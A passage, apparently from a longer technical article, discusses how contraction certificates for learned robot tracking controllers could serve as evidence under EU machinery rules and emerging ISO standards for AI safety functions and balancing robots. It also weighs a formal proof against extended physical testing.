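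It also depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which is not in the Regulation's list of definitions. Most controllers in this field have fixed weights after training, but Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that a system trained before deployment can still count as self-evolving if its design lets it adapt its behavior based on that learning. This reading is not binding, but a manufacturer would be wise to settle the point early. On 5 November 2026, the Commission's expert group approved draft chapters of an official guide, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery compliance firm. The chapters may still change.

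The European Union does not prescribe contraction or any other proof method for such controllers. A contraction certificate could count as evidence in several places:

- Movement limits. The control system of a self-evolving machine must not cause "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". A reference with its tube and margins inside that space is direct evidence, as long as the assumptions hold.
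- Technical documentation. The manufacturer must include the results of design calculations and tests. Where sensor data control the safety-related operations of an autonomous machine, the file must also describe the system's capabilities and limitations, where appropriate. The region, residual limit and reference set belong there.
- Records. Self-evolving machines must allow recording of data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, which the manufacturer keeps for one year. If the runtime monitors are part of such a system, their logs could supply some of these data.
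- Changes. A manufacturer with a type-examination certificate must report modifications that may affect conformity and obtain additional approval for them. Retraining the network could be such a change, and it also invalidates the old contraction proof.

Even with a certificate, an autonomous mobile machine must operate in a protected enclosure, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment.

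The rules on AI in machinery are still changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removes machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. IBF Solutions reports that the first of these, EN 18286:2026, received official recognition on 14 October 2026. It covers quality management, so a convergence proof would be at most a small part of the evidence needed to meet it.

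ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, gives guidance on using AI in functional safety, which concerns systems that must act correctly to prevent harm. It covers three uses: AI can be part of a safety function, a conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls, or engineers can use AI to design safety functions. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes a planned specification, TS 22440-1, that would set requirements for the same uses. A learned tracking controller fits most easily into the second use, with a conventional safety function guarding the equipment. The contraction certificate then supports the claim that the safety function will rarely have to act, and an error in the proof is less dangerous with that function in place.

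ISO revised its main standards for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2, in 2025. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the 10218 standards do not address the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots. The resulting draft, ISO/CD 25785-1, covers industrial robots that move on legs, wheels or by other means and need active control to stay balanced. It is under committee review, and DIN's *Robotics* lists a project, begun in March 2026, to adopt it as a European standard. A separate ISO working draft covers other industrial mobile robots.

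Convergence matters more directly to safety for a balancing robot than for the cart. The draft applies to robots that may become unstable without power and so may fall when switched off. Evidence that the controller recovers from a push would be relevant, but it would have to cover foot impacts and motor limits, which most contraction proofs leave out. The draft excludes flying robots and places open to the public.

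### Proof or more testing

A conditional proof is useful because it gives engineers a list of conditions they can check. Once the cart's designers know that the residual must stay below 0.02, they know what to measure and when to stop the cart. The proof also covers every permitted reference, including untested ones. Tsukamoto and colleagues consider explicit bounds on the tracking error "almost essential" for safe real-world control.

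The opposing worry is that people will remember the word "certified" and forget the conditions. The proofs can also be wrong. A system whose trajectories all move apart would pass the test that Zinage and colleagues published for ContractionPPO, and a reviewer who saw only the pass would not notice the error.

Tests on the real robot include the combined effects of motor limits, delay and wear without a model of them. If 299 independent runs all succeed, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs, all successful. Either result is weak evidence about the failure rate in a new warehouse with sharper corners.

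When the tube is several times wider than the errors seen in varied tests, another week of testing will probably reveal more than a slightly better metric would. A proof is more valuable when references vary too much to sample well. It can also guide testing. For the cart, motor shortfall, delay and heading error all count toward the same limit of 0.02, so each may be acceptable alone but not together with the others. The most informative tests would therefore combine the heaviest load, the longest delay and the sharpest permitted turn.
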